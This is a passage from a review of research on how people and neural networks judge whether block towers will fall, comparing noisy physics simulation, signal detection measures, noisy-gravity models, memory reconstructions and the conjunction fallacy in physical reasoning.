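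The network and people therefore seem to share many errors, but a single picture can hide how far a block sticks out towards or away from the camera, which would mislead any viewer. Calabro and colleagues also recorded the eye movements of 40 people, who tended to look at the parts of the picture that most affected the network's answer. They take these results as evidence that people rely on learned visual cues. But they compared the network only with exact physics, which had also matched people poorly in 2013, when noisy simulation did much better. Zhang and colleagues had compared networks directly with noisy simulation in 2016.

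A network can judge stability much as people do even when most of its layers have not been trained on towers. In *Human-Like Judgments of Stability Emerge from Purely Perceptual Features*, Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019) took a network trained on ImageNet and kept almost all its weights fixed, letting only the layers that rescale its signals adjust to the new images. They trained a small classifier to predict stability from the network's internal features (a frozen encoder and probe). The classifier's answers had a correlation of 0.723 with people's average answers, close to the 0.726 between one person's answers and the average of the others'. The classifier was correct for 92.3% of two-block towers and 78.6% of six-block towers, compared with 94% and 79.8% for people.

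Conwell and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each number of blocks, so these results don't show whether a classifier trained on towers of one size would work on towers of another. They also tried features from a second network, which had learned only to reproduce pictures of towers. For two-block towers, the classifier scored 80% on new pictures from its own set but no better than chance on the pictures that people had judged. The researchers attribute this gap to slight differences between the two sets of pictures.

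Li and colleagues compared their network with eight people, who rated six scenes from each of 16 groups. The network was more accurate in most groups. People more often wrongly expected a tall tower to fall. The network made more mistakes on towers several blocks deep, where some blocks hide others. The correlation between people and the network ranged from 0.44 to 0.66, depending on the number of blocks.

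In Li and colleagues' results, the network's accuracy fell by more percentage points than people's as towers grew from 4 blocks to 14, for every combination of depth and block size. For single-layer towers of equal blocks, for example, the network fell from 91.7% to 79.2%, while people fell from 79.1% to 71.9%. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that the network's accuracy declined more slowly, and conclude that it generalises better. With only 48 human answers per group, the data are too limited to establish whose accuracy declined faster.

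### A cue that checks one block at a time

Lerer and colleagues thought PhysNet must be using local features of a tower, because its predictions also worked for tower sizes that were not in its training data. They covered small parts of each picture with a grey patch and recorded how the prediction changed. In their examples, the patch changed the prediction most when it was near an unstable joint or a block that held the tower up. Groth and colleagues blurred parts of the picture instead. In 79.9% of unstable stacks, the most influential spot lay within a box around the faulty object and the first object to fall, but a random spot on the tower would lie within that box 59% of the time.

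A network that attends to the right joint may still apply the wrong rule there, such as checking each block only against its neighbour. This rule can be applied to any number of blocks, so a network could carry it over to new tower sizes.

In *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2019) generated 4,000 towers in four categories to test whether a network relies on this cue. They call a tower locally stable if each block would balance on the one beneath it with nothing on top, and globally stable if the whole tower stands. The examples in the table are again towers of three 1 m cubes, and B and C are the strong lean and the counterweight tower from earlier.

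| Category | Centres of upper cubes (m) | Locally stable? | Globally stable? | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.40 | yes | yes | easy |
| B | 0.40, 0.80 | yes | no | hard |
| C | 0.60, 0.20 | no | yes | hard |
| D | 0.60, 0.60 | no | no | easy |

The local cue is always right for the easy towers and always wrong for the hard ones. Fuchs and colleagues trained Inception-v4 on different parts of this set and tested it on all four categories.

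When Fuchs and colleagues trained the network on all four categories of tower, it was wrong about 2% of the easy towers and 6% of the hard ones. When they trained it only on easy towers, it still did very well on new easy towers, but its accuracy on hard ones was 66%. A network that used only the local cue would have scored 0% on the hard towers, so this one had also learned something else. When they trained it only on hard towers, its accuracy averaged 51% over the four categories. They describe this as the level of random guessing, but a network that had learned the cue in reverse would also average 50%, because it would get every hard tower right and every easy one wrong.

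They then tried to change what the network relied on. They attached a small second network, which they call a stethoscope, to one of the main network's late layers and trained it to answer a different question from the same internal features. The main network's training penalty became:

total penalty = penalty for global stability + λ × penalty for the stethoscope's question

If λ is zero, the stethoscope only measures how easily it can read the answer from the features. A positive λ pushes the main network towards features that help the stethoscope, and a negative λ pushes it towards features that make the stethoscope fail.

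Fuchs and colleagues suppressed the cue by training the stethoscope to detect local stability and making λ negative. The main network still learned global stability from easy towers only, but its accuracy on hard towers rose from 66% to 88%, and it stayed accurate on easy ones. With a positive λ, accuracy on hard towers fell. This is good evidence that the local cue caused many of the original errors. However, the method requires someone to identify and label the cue in advance, and the stethoscope's training included hard towers. The main network also got worse at predicting global stability if λ was too strongly negative.

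Suppression made the information about local stability harder to use but did not erase it. When the researchers froze the main network and continued training the stethoscope, the stethoscope recovered its original accuracy on local stability.

For the network trained on hard towers, the stethoscope instead had to identify the joint at which an unstable tower gives way, and λ was positive. Average accuracy over the four categories rose from 51% to 90%.

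A similar cue may explain why probes trained on another network's features failed to transfer between kinds of scene. In *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022) trained probes on a frozen ImageNet network to tell stable scenes from unstable ones. The probes were 60.1% accurate for block towers, 75% for everyday objects and 71.4% for people in precarious positions, but accuracy was close to chance when a probe trained on one kind of scene was tested on another. The researchers suggest that the tower probe may have used how far each block was displaced from the one beneath, which would not help with a person on a ladder. A network that had itself been trained on stability, unlike this one, might do better.

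Fuchs and colleagues did not test people on their towers, so their study does not show whether the local cue misleads people too. The network's errors would differ from the illusion that a noisy simulation predicts. A viewer who relied only on the local cue would be wrong about both of the hard towers in the table. With a position error of 0.1 m per cube, a noisy simulation correctly predicts a fall for the category B tower in about 84% of runs. For the category C tower, it predicts a fall in about 40% of runs, so it is usually right there too. People's answers to towers like these would help show whether they rely on the local cue or on simulation.

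## The 2016 contest on balanced towers and unfamiliar block counts

The two groups that trained networks on towers in 2016 compared the networks with people, but neither tested a noisy simulation on the same towers. Zhang and colleagues did that later the same year. In four experiments, they tested whether each kind of model makes the same mistakes as people and whether it still works when the number of blocks changes.

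### The towers, the simulation and the networks

Most of the test towers had four 1 m cubes, one per level. A program drew each cube's horizontal position from a normal distribution centred on the cube below, with a standard deviation of 0.29 m, so that half of the towers stood. It then rendered each tower from a camera about 11 m away and 3 m above the ground. The camera's direction varied over a quarter circle, so a cube could stick out sideways in one picture and towards the viewer in another.

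Online workers judged the pictures in groups of ten, with four obvious cases mixed in. The researchers collected 80 responses for each group and accepted only those from people who got all four obvious cases right.

The simulation had to work out where the cubes were before it could predict anything. Zhang and colleagues gave it pictures of each tower from three viewpoints, 45° apart, and used Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a guided random search. The program starts with a guess at the number of cubes and their positions. At each step it changes the guess slightly at random, draws the pictures that the new guess would produce, and compares them with the real ones. (Zhang and colleagues blurred the images, which makes a near miss count for more than a wild one.)

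The program keeps a new guess if it is more probable than the old one, and sometimes keeps it even if it is less probable. In the standard form of the method, if the new guess is half as probable as the old one, the program keeps it half the time. Keeping some less probable guesses stops the search from settling on the first fairly good match. Over many steps, the program visits each arrangement roughly in proportion to its probability, so the result includes some measure of how uncertain the positions are.

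The program ran 20 simulations of each tower, starting from the inferred arrangement. Each simulation began by shifting the cubes at random. For the first second, a random horizontal force pushed on the bottom cube, changing direction 50 times a second. The researchers supplied the cubes' size, density and friction.

The networks judged one picture at a time. LeNet is a small convolutional network designed to read handwritten digits. AlexNet is larger, with five convolutional layers instead of two. Zhang and colleagues trained both from scratch and also trained a copy of AlexNet that had been pretrained to classify objects in ImageNet.

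### Accuracy on standing and falling towers

The first experiment used 1,000 new pictures of four-cube towers. Without noise, the simulation's accuracy was 94.2%. It fell to 83.2% with position errors that had a standard deviation of 0.1 m, to 79.5% with pushes that had a strength of 40 on the researchers' scale, and to 70.3% with both. As the noise increased, the simulation's correlation with people's answers rose from at least 0.45 to at least 0.60.

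Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 m and 40 from then on because these settings made the simulation match people in both accuracy and correlation. Its overall accuracy is therefore not independent evidence that it works as people do. The way its errors divide between towers that stand and towers that fall is more informative.

| Judge | All towers | Standing towers | Falling towers |
|---|---|---|---|
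| People | 65.5% | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Noisy simulation | 70.3% | 40.7% | 99.0% |
| LeNet, 200,000 training pictures | 90.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| AlexNet, 200,000 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| Pretrained AlexNet, 200,000 | 94.6% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| LeNet, 1,000 | 68.7% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| AlexNet, 1,000 | 70.9% | 71.8% | 70.1% |
| Pretrained AlexNet, 1,000 | 73.4% | 72.5% | 74.2% |

People misjudged most of the towers that stood but almost none of those that fell. The simulation's errors were just as lopsided, while every network was about equally accurate on both kinds of tower.

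Networks trained on 200,000 pictures were much more accurate than people, so they made few errors to compare with people's. The second experiment therefore used networks trained on as few as 100 pictures. About 1,000 pictures were enough to match people's overall accuracy, and networks trained on that many still showed no asymmetry. However, LeNet's answers correlated better with people's when it was trained on 1,000 pictures than when it was fully trained.

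### Separating skill from a lean towards "falls"

Accuracy depends both on how well a judge can tell standing towers from falling ones and on how readily the judge answers "falls". Signal detection theory separates these two factors. It assumes that each tower gives the judge some evidence that it will fall, and that the judge answers "falls" if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Falling towers give more evidence on average, but the amounts for falling and standing towers overlap.

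Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the two standard measures, d′ and the criterion c, in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. d′ is the distance between the groups' averages, in standard deviations, so a judge who can't tell the groups apart has a d′ of 0. The criterion c is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means the judge leans towards "falls".

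Both measures come from the hit rate, which is the share of falling towers that the judge says will fall, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of standing towers that the judge says will fall:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. People's hit rate was 0.929, and their false-alarm rate was 1 − 0.380 = 0.620. The corresponding z values are 1.47 and 0.31, so d′ is 1.16 and c is −0.89.

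Zhang and colleagues did not report these measures. The values below are new calculations from their accuracy figures.

| Judge | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.16 | −0.89 |
| Noisy simulation | 2.09 | −1.28 |
| LeNet, 200,000 | 2.59 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained AlexNet, 200,000 | 3.21 | −0.01 |
| LeNet, 1,000 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Pretrained AlexNet, 1,000 | 1.25 | −0.03 |

People distinguished stable from unstable towers slightly better than LeNet did after training on 1,000 pictures, but they scored about three percentage points lower because they were biased towards answering "falls". They gave that answer 77% of the time, although only half of the towers fell. With the same ability to tell the towers apart (d′) and no bias, they would have scored about 72%. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example from memory research, in which two people with the same d′ of 2.0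 score 84% and 74% because one of them is strongly biased towards one answer.

The simulation looks less like people on these measures than in the accuracy table. Its d′ is nearly twice theirs, and its bias toward answering "fall" is stronger. But careless answers by people could explain most of this gap. If the simulation had answered at random on about 12% of towers, it would have been correct on about 92.9% of the falling towers and 41.9% of the standing ones, close to people's 92.9% and 38.0%.

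These figures are approximate because they pool the answers of many people and the formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of tower. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes/no answers alone can't test that assumption. But no reasonable correction would remove the large difference between people's lean and the networks'.

### Balanced towers

In the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how precarious a standing tower looks with a scale they call visual instability. In effect, it is ten times the largest horizontal distance, in metres, between any cube's centre and the centre of mass of the cubes above it. A tower falls if its value exceeds 5. A tower with a value of 4 has a cube whose load is centred 0.4 m from the cube's centre and 0.1 m from its edge.

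The researchers generated 100 standing towers at each level from 1 to 4 and restricted the camera positions so the offsets were easy to see. The networks' accuracy barely changed between levels, and LeNet still classified 93% of the level 4 towers correctly. People and the simulation did worse as the level rose, and at level 4 both consistently predicted a fall. Poor visibility cannot be the main reason for people's mistakes with these towers.

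The simulation's errors at level 4 probably depend on the pushes as well as the position noise. If one joint is 0.4 m off centre and the others are centred, position noise of 0.1 m per cube makes the tower fall in at most about 24% of runs. More joints near the limit would raise that figure, but the definition of level 4 requires only one.

Because all 400 towers stood, this experiment can't distinguish poor discrimination from a bias toward answering "falls". Someone who saw the offsets fairly accurately but needed very little evidence to answer "falls" would also do worse at each level. Zhang and colleagues tested AlexNet on falling towers that look stable, and it classified more than 93% of them correctly, but they give no human results for those towers.

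### Three blocks and five blocks

The fourth experiment tested models on towers of three and five cubes, with 200 pictures of each. The networks had seen only four-cube towers in training. Zhang and colleagues changed the spread of the cubes so that half of the towers still stood.

| Judge | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 200,000 | 50.5% | 88.5% | 64.0% |
| AlexNet, 200,000 | 52.5% | 89.5% | 65.5% |
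| Pretrained AlexNet, 200,000 | 51.0% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| LeNet, 1,000 | 57.0% | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| AlexNet, 1,000 | 54.0% | 62.0% | 64.5% |
| Pretrained AlexNet, 1,000 | 55.0% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Noisy simulation | 72.0% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| People | 76.5% | 68.5% | 59.0% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks could not straightforwardly transfer what they had learned to scenes outside the training set. Their results support this, because the fully trained networks did no better than chance on three-block towers, which people found easier than four-block ones.

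On towers of five blocks, pretrained AlexNet scored 78.5%, almost 20 points more than people and 22.5 more than the simulation. With 200 pictures, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the simulation's 56.0% is not clearly better than guessing. Averaged over the two unfamiliar block counts, pretrained AlexNet scored 64.8% and the simulation 64.0%.

Like people, the simulation gets steadily less accurate as the number of blocks increases, whereas the networks are worst on the shortest towers. This is evidence that the simulation resembles people more closely than the networks do, but it does not show that simulations generalise more accurately.

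Zhang and colleagues also had to adjust the simulation by scaling the push to the number of cubes the program inferred. A taller tower is heavier, so the same push would disturb it less. The adjustment is reasonable, but nobody made a corresponding one to the networks.

A network that scores about 50% may also still be able to tell standing towers from falling ones. Suppose a network separates standing and falling three-block towers as well as LeNet separates four-block ones, with a d′ of 2.59, but the new size shifts its evidence for every tower three standard deviations towards the same answer. It would give that answer almost every time and score about 52%. A few labelled three-block towers would then be enough to correct its threshold, whereas a network that had learned nothing useful about three-block towers would have to learn to distinguish them from scratch. The published accuracies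 don't distinguish these cases, because they combine standing and falling towers.

Such a shift plausibly arises because three-block towers have only two joints that can fail, so their cubes must be more spread out if half of the towers are to fall. A network that had learned how much spread is dangerous in a four-block tower would predict "falls" too often for three blocks. Five-block towers need a smaller spread, so the same network would predict "falls" too rarely. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the typical offsets along with the number of blocks.

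Other networks have done well on shorter towers. PhysNet, trained on two and four blocks, had already scored 84.5% on three. In *Modeling the Intuitive Physics of Stability Judgments*, Conwell and Alvarez (2018) trained a network on a single tower size, as Zhang and colleagues had. They took VGG16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further on 100,000 pictures of three-block towers. It scored 91% on new three-block towers, and they report only a minor drop for two, four and five blocks. Their test statistics imply accuracies of about 81%, 84% and 74% respectively, so the drop for five blocks was more than minor, though all three results are far above chance.

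Their task was easier because they shifted the blocks only from side to side and the test camera faced the tower directly, so every offset was visible. People scored between 82% and 87% on these towers. It is unclear whether the better transfer came from the simpler towers, the different network or something else, but the 2016 failure on three blocks does not happen with every convolutional network trained on one tower size.

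A network can generalise to new towers without using a correct rule. Conwell and Alvarez found that the average offset across a tower's joints best predicted their network's answers, whereas the largest offset best predicted people's. Only the largest offset determines whether a tower falls. A four-block tower with offsets of 0.6, 0 and 0 m falls, while one with three offsets of 0.4 m stands. A network that relied on the average would rate the second tower more likely to fall, because its average offset is 0.4 m and the first tower's is 0.2 m.

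### Why people might lean towards "falls"

The noisy simulation shared the asymmetry in people's errors, but the networks did not. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that people have a mental model of physical causes, which they run forward with some noise. They allowed that networks trained on more varied scenes and judgments might behave more like people.

The networks had little opportunity to develop a bias toward either answer, however, because Zhang and colleagues trained them to answer correctly on a set in which half of the towers stood. Any consistent bias would have increased the training penalty. The results show that this kind of training doesn't produce the human error, but not that only a simulation can produce it.

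A judge who expects most towers to fall should also lean. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the criterion that yields the most correct answers when one outcome is more common. For towers, it is:

c = ln(share that stand / share that fall) / d′

In Zhang and colleagues' uniformly random arrangements, 75% of towers would fall. For a judge who expects that rate and has the same d′ as people (1.16), the best criterion is ln(0.25/0.75)/1.16, or about −0.94. People's criterion was −0.89. Without running any simulation, this judge would correctly classify 36% of the standing towers and 94% of the falling ones, compared with 38% and 93% for people.

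The same formula shows why a prior expectation affects a poor judge more than a good one. With the best criterion for a world in which 75% of towers fall, the fully trained LeNet would still classify about 81% of the standing towers correctly, but the LeNet trained on 1,000 pictures would classify only 26% correctly. Training a network on a set with more falling towers would be a simple way to test whether unbalanced examples produce human-like errors. Training on people's answers could also produce these errors, but would not explain where people's bias came from.

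The close numerical match does not show that people have this expectation. Most stacks people see in daily life are standing, so experience might teach the opposite. An expectation should also change with feedback, but feedback did not improve people's answers in the 2013 study.

People may instead lean toward predicting a fall because trusting a pile that then collapses can be dangerous, while avoiding one that would have stood usually does little harm. Maniscalco and colleagues note that the best criterion depends on the rewards for each kind of answer as well as on how common each outcome is.

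In a 2011 study by Samuel and Kerzel, summarised in *Human causal perception in a cube-stacking task* (Bahr, Zetzsche and Maldonado, 2025), people judged whether single asymmetric objects would fall left, fall right or stay up. They called barely stable objects unstable, and errors in locating the centre of mass did not explain this. The bias was stronger for wider objects, which might seem heavier and more dangerous, and it weakened after the researchers explained the physical rule. Samuel and Kerzel concluded that people leave a safety margin.

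These single objects are also hard to explain by position noise alone, because the noise biases judgements of towers through the need for several joints to hold at once. A simulation would need something more, such as the unseen pushes, to produce the bias for single objects.

Bahr and colleagues tested the simplest tower, two cubes of equal size. They showed 33 people 300 stacks, each from three viewpoints and with no time limit. The upper cube could be off centre in any direction. People again judged many stable stacks to be unstable. For most people, the area that seemed safe was roughly a square turned by 45°, which excluded the corners, so their errors did not form a margin of constant width around the lower cube.

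Position noise explains some of this. If each cube's position has an error of 10 cm in each direction, a stack whose upper cube is centred 5 cm inside the middle of one edge stands in about 64% of simulations. Near a corner, with the centre 5 cm inside two edges, the stack stands in only 41%, because the centre must stay within both edges. But a square turned by 45° also excludes points well inside the corner. With the same noise, a stack whose upper cube is centred 20 cm inside both edges would still stand in 85% of simulations.

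Bahr and colleagues suggest that people think about what would happen if something disturbed the stack. Near a corner, pushes from more directions can tip the upper cube off. This explanation fits the unseen forces in the simulation models better than it fits the position noise. But it also fits a safety margin that accounts for direction, so it doesn't show that people simulate.

Models without a simulator can show a related tendency. In *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested nine openly available vision-language models on stacks of objects. All nine shifted towards predicting a collapse when the objects were badly misaligned. Han and colleagues attribute this to human-like expectations that the models acquired from their training data. The parallel is only partial, because several of the models, unlike people, still leaned towards "stands" on the misaligned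 stacks.

### The reply from perceptual features

Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019), in *Shared Representations of Stability in Humans, Supervised, & Unsupervised Neural Networks*, argued that people may judge towers from visual features, without simulation. Their evidence came from the frozen ImageNet network and stability classifier whose answers had closely matched people's. In this version of the study, 81 people judged towers of two to six blocks and were right about 84% of the time. The classifiers averaged 87.7% accuracy, and their confidence correlated at 0.81 with the share of people who thought a tower would stand.

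The researchers compared how well 12 geometric measures of a tower predicted the answers of people and of the network. The best predictor for both was the largest offset between any block and the centre of mass of the blocks above it, which explained 91.6% of the variance in people's answers and 94.7% in the network's. Visual instability is this offset multiplied by ten.

This similarity is weaker evidence than it appears. The largest offset determines whether a tower stands, so it will predict the answers of any accurate judge. Conwell and colleagues reply that three of their other measures, such as the number of failing joints, also determine the outcome perfectly but predicted the answers less well. But those three measures are zero for every standing tower, so they can't indicate which standing towers people will find difficult, while the largest offset can. A noisy simulation would also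 make most of its mistakes on towers whose largest offset is near the limit.

The speed of people's judgments is a better argument for visual features. In another condition, Conwell and colleagues showed each tower for a quarter of a second, covered it with a picture of a wall of blocks, and gave people 1.5 seconds to answer. Accuracy fell but remained between 66% and 77%, depending on tower size. A brief look is evidently enough for a fairly good judgment. But people could still have run a few quick simulations from a rough impression, especially as they had time to do so after the picture disappeared.

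The network that had learned only to reproduce pictures of towers gave mixed results. The first classifier used the network's compressed summary of each picture and scored at most 63.5% on the towers people had judged. When the classifier instead used the last convolutional layer, it averaged 86%. Whether such a network seems to contain information about stability therefore depends on which part of it the classifier uses.

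These studies don't explain people's bias toward answering "unstable". *Human Stability Judgments are Mimicked by Deep Nets* (Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez, 2019) found that the share of "stable" answers varied with the largest offset in almost the same way for people and networks. This may be because people were less biased on these towers. Half of the towers stood, and people judged 84% of all towers correctly, so they must have been right about at least 68% of the standing ones, compared with 38% in 2016. People were similarly accurate in the earlier study by Conwell and Alvarez, which offset the blocks in only one direction. If the bias shrinks when offsets are easier to judge, both the noise explanation and the prior explanation can account for it.

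Conwell and colleagues argue that critics apply a stricter standard of generalisation to networks than to simulations. They regard each of their classifiers, one per tower size, as a model of one task, much as a psychologist might fit new parameters to each experiment. They point out that the 2016 simulation also had settings specific to block towers, including the push. This is a fair defence of the classifiers as descriptions of human answers, but it doesn't explain how one person can judge two blocks and then six without training on each.

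Comparing towers with the same largest offset would be a more direct test. One four-cube tower could have one joint 0.4 m off centre and two centred joints, while another has all three joints 0.4 m off centre. Both stand, and both have a visual instability of 4. In a noisy simulation with position errors of 0.1 m per cube, the first tower falls in 19% to 24% of runs, depending on which joint is off centre, and the second falls in about 51%. A judge who relied only on the largest offset would give the same answer for both.

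## Tall towers and joint events: human errors that tested the simulation account

Noise in block positions helps to explain why people expect balanced towers to fall. Two other human errors are harder for the simulation account to explain. People tend to see tall stacks as less stable than short ones, even when both would stand. They also sometimes rate the combination of two physical events as more likely than one of those events, which is logically impossible. Supporters of the simulation account have responded to each error by changing the model.

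### Noise in the direction of gravity

In the 2011 tower experiment, height predicted people's stability ratings better than exact physics did. Position noise explains only part of height's effect, and it can't explain why a single tall block on the floor might look unsteady.

In 2024 Huang and Liu proposed another source of noise in *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference*. In their model every block is exactly where it appears to be, but gravity pulls in a slightly different direction in each simulation.

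To measure this spread in people, they showed ten participants unstable stacks of ten blocks. A camera circled each stack, and participants had one second to imagine how it would collapse. The stack then fell with gravity tilted between 0° and 45°, and participants said whether the collapse looked normal. With no tilt, they accepted 91% of collapses. Acceptance declined gradually as the tilt grew, following a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 19.9°. At that angle, participants accepted about half of the collapses. Individual spreads ranged from 11.1° to 37.1°.

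The curve stayed the same when a wall on one side ruled out wind from that direction. When Huang and Liu turned the scene upside down, so that blocks fell upwards, the spread was 17.2°. People with a wider spread in one version tended to have a wider spread in the other (a correlation of 0.91). Huang and Liu concluded that the uncertainty is in people's internal model of gravity. However, someone who had an exact sense of gravity but was unsure where the blocks were would also accept a range of collapses as normal.

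Ten other people then rated the stability of 60 stacks, 34 of which were stable. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with a simulation that used exact gravity and at 0.75 with one that averaged 100 runs with noisy gravity. The two models differed more in how closely they matched the average rating, which correlation ignores. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings averaged 0.31 below the exact simulation's predictions but only 0.04 away from the noisy simulation's. This comparison assumes that people's ratings measure the same thing as the models' predictions, which are the share of blocks that stay in place.

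In the model's favour, Huang and Liu measured the spread in a separate task rather than fitting it to these ratings. But different people did the two tasks, so the study can't show whether people with a wider spread are also more likely to expect a collapse.

Noisy gravity affects tall objects more for a geometric reason. If gravity tilts by an angle θ directly towards one side of an object, its pull through the centre of mass meets the floor at a different point, shifted sideways by:

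shift = height of the centre of mass × tan θ

An object topples if its centre of mass passes the edge of its base. The blocks in the study measured 1.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 units. A block standing on end has its centre of mass 0.6 above the floor and 0.2 from the nearest edge, so it topples if tilted more than 18.4° (tan θ = 0.2/0.6). A block lying flat needs a tilt of at least 45°. With a spread of 19.9°, tilts directly towards a side would exceed 18.4° about 35% of the time and 45° about 2% of the time.

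Huang and Liu found the same pattern in simulated stacks of ten blocks. The taller the stack, the more their model underestimated its stability. They did not ask people to rate these stacks, so the model errs in the same direction as people, but we don't know whether its errors are as large. The 35% looks too high, as few people would give a block standing on end a one-in-three chance of toppling by itself.

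Tilting gravity by 20° has the same effect as keeping it vertical and adding a steady sideways pull on every block, about 36% as strong as the downward pull. Noisy gravity is therefore hard to distinguish from the unseen forces in the 2013 model. Huang and Liu accept that a model with exact gravity and suitable outside disturbances would be theoretically equivalent to theirs. They prefer noisy gravity because people's spread barely changed with the wall or the upside-down scene.

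They also asked where the spread might come from, using a program that learned gravity's direction by trial and error. The program initially treated every direction as equally likely, including upwards. For each stack, it drew three directions, simulated the outcome for each and compared the results with what happened under real gravity. The worse a direction's prediction was, the less likely that direction became. After 100,000 stacks of 2 to 15 blocks, the remaining directions clustered around the vertical with a spread of 21.6°, close to the human figure.

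The agreement is less striking than it seems, because the result depends on the stacks used for training. When all the stacks had the same number of blocks, the spread narrowed as that number grew, since taller stacks reveal a small tilt more often. The result also depends on the learning rule, which moves each direction's weight part of the way towards its latest score. The weight therefore hovers around the average score, and more experience doesn't narrow the spread. A learner that accumulated evidence against wrong directions would eventually rule out almost every direction except the vertical.

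### Towers rebuilt from memory

When people remember unstable towers, they err in the opposite direction from when they judge them. Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, showed each of 100 people two random six-block towers for one second each. A second after a tower vanished, its blocks reappeared scattered on the floor of a virtual room, and people dragged them back into place, following instructions that never mentioned stability. A released block dropped straight down and stuck where it landed, so people could rebuild even a tower that could not stand.

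The researchers then ran a physics engine on each original and its copy and counted the blocks that moved. A second experiment tested another 100 people on four-block towers, which are easier to remember.

| Original towers | Copy more stable | Same | Copy less stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six blocks, unstable (56) | 36 | 11 | 9 |
| Six blocks, stable (144) | not possible | 98 | 46 |
| Four blocks, unstable (32) | 18 | 13 | 1 |
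| Four blocks, stable (168) | not possible | 134 | 34 |

Copies of unstable towers were usually steadier than the originals. Uddenberg and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because instability attracts attention and memory often exaggerates striking features.

Some of this effect could come from careless copying. A tower that loses all its blocks can't become less stable, so random errors can only leave its stability unchanged or increase it. Across all the towers, more copies lost stability than gained it, 55 to 36 for six-block towers and 35 to 18 for four-block towers. But the bias also appeared in how far the blocks fell and spread, and it remained when the researchers kept only the copies that closely matched the original outline. Comparing people's copies with randomly disturbed ones would show how much of the bias random errors don't explain.

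Uddenberg and colleagues suggest that people may feel an urge to straighten a wobbly pile, or may remember that each block rested securely on the one beneath it, as it did in every tower they saw. Alternatively, people may expect objects to be stable, and this may distort their memory. If so, it would be harder to attribute people's tendency to answer "falls" in the 2016 experiments to an expectation that most towers collapse. Noise in the simulation would also have to be strong enough to overcome the memory bias whenever people judge a tower they can no longer see.

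### Rating two events above one

The second error, known as the conjunction fallacy, has a long history outside physics. In a well-known study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a woman concerned with social justice, and 85% of them thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. The first description can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

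Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, looked for the same error in physical predictions, because a model that pools complete simulations can't produce it. Suppose someone runs ten simulations of a cannonball flying towards a falling ball. The cannonball hits the ball in six runs, and the ball lands on grass in five of those. It also lands on grass in one of the four runs without a hit. "Hit and grass" then happens in five runs and "grass" in six. Every run that contains both events also contains each one, so the count for both can never be higher than the count for either one, however noisy or wrong the simulated physics is.

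A person who runs a fresh set of simulations for each question can still, by chance, rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. For example, if the true probabilities are 40% for both events together and 45% for the single event, someone who runs five simulations per question will rate both together higher about 32% of the time. But over many people and scenes, the average rating for both together should still be lower.

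In the first experiment, 60 people watched clips lasting about 0.7 seconds. A pink sphere fell towards a hole in a grassy field while a cannonball flew towards the sphere, and the clip stopped before they could meet. Eight scenes appeared twice, separated by unrelated ones. On one viewing, people rated how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass, and on the other, they rated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. Nobody reported noticing the repeats until the researchers asked about them.

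Of the 60 people, 72% gave the higher average rating to the two events together. They might have misread the question, perhaps by taking "and" to mean "or", or by rating how likely the grass was if the cannonball hit. The second experiment therefore gave each of 180 people one of three wordings, including "How likely is it that both will happen", and the error was about the same size for each wording. The third experiment tested 100 people on three new kinds of scene.

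| Scene | People | Both events | One event | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannonball and sphere | 60 | 44.69% | 37.40% | 7.29 |
| Cannonball and sphere, three wordings | 180 | 46.53% | 39.35% | 7.18 |
| Two balls flying towards a bucket | 100 | 43.15% | 33.07% | 10.08 |
| One ball that may bounce off a backstop into a tube | 100 | 34.73% | 31.03% | 3.70 |
| Tower with a block of unknown weight | 100 | 44.77% | 40.00% | 4.77 |

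In the tower scenes, people rated how likely the tower was to stay standing, and how likely it was both that a red block was heavy and that the tower would stay standing. The scenes were still pictures, so the error doesn't depend on short clips or fast collisions.

*A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that, across several new kinds of scene, the conjunction error occurred in some but not others. In follow-up work, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found that people who made large errors about physical events did not tend to make large errors on problems like the Linda problem, which suggests that the physical error has a separate cause.

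### Simulating only part of the scene

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, proposed such a cause. The argument against simulation assumes that people simulate every object for every question. They may instead leave out an object that the question doesn't mention. The model works as follows:

1. If the question names the cannonball, the person simulates both objects.
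2. If the question names only the sphere, the person includes the cannonball with probability s.
3. If the cannonball is included, the answer allows for both a hit and a miss.
4. If it is left out, the sphere simply drops straight down.

Let h be the probability of a hit, a the probability of landing on grass after a hit, and b the probability of landing on grass without one. The two ratings are then:

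both events = h × a

grass = s × [h × a + (1 − h) × b] + (1 − s) × b

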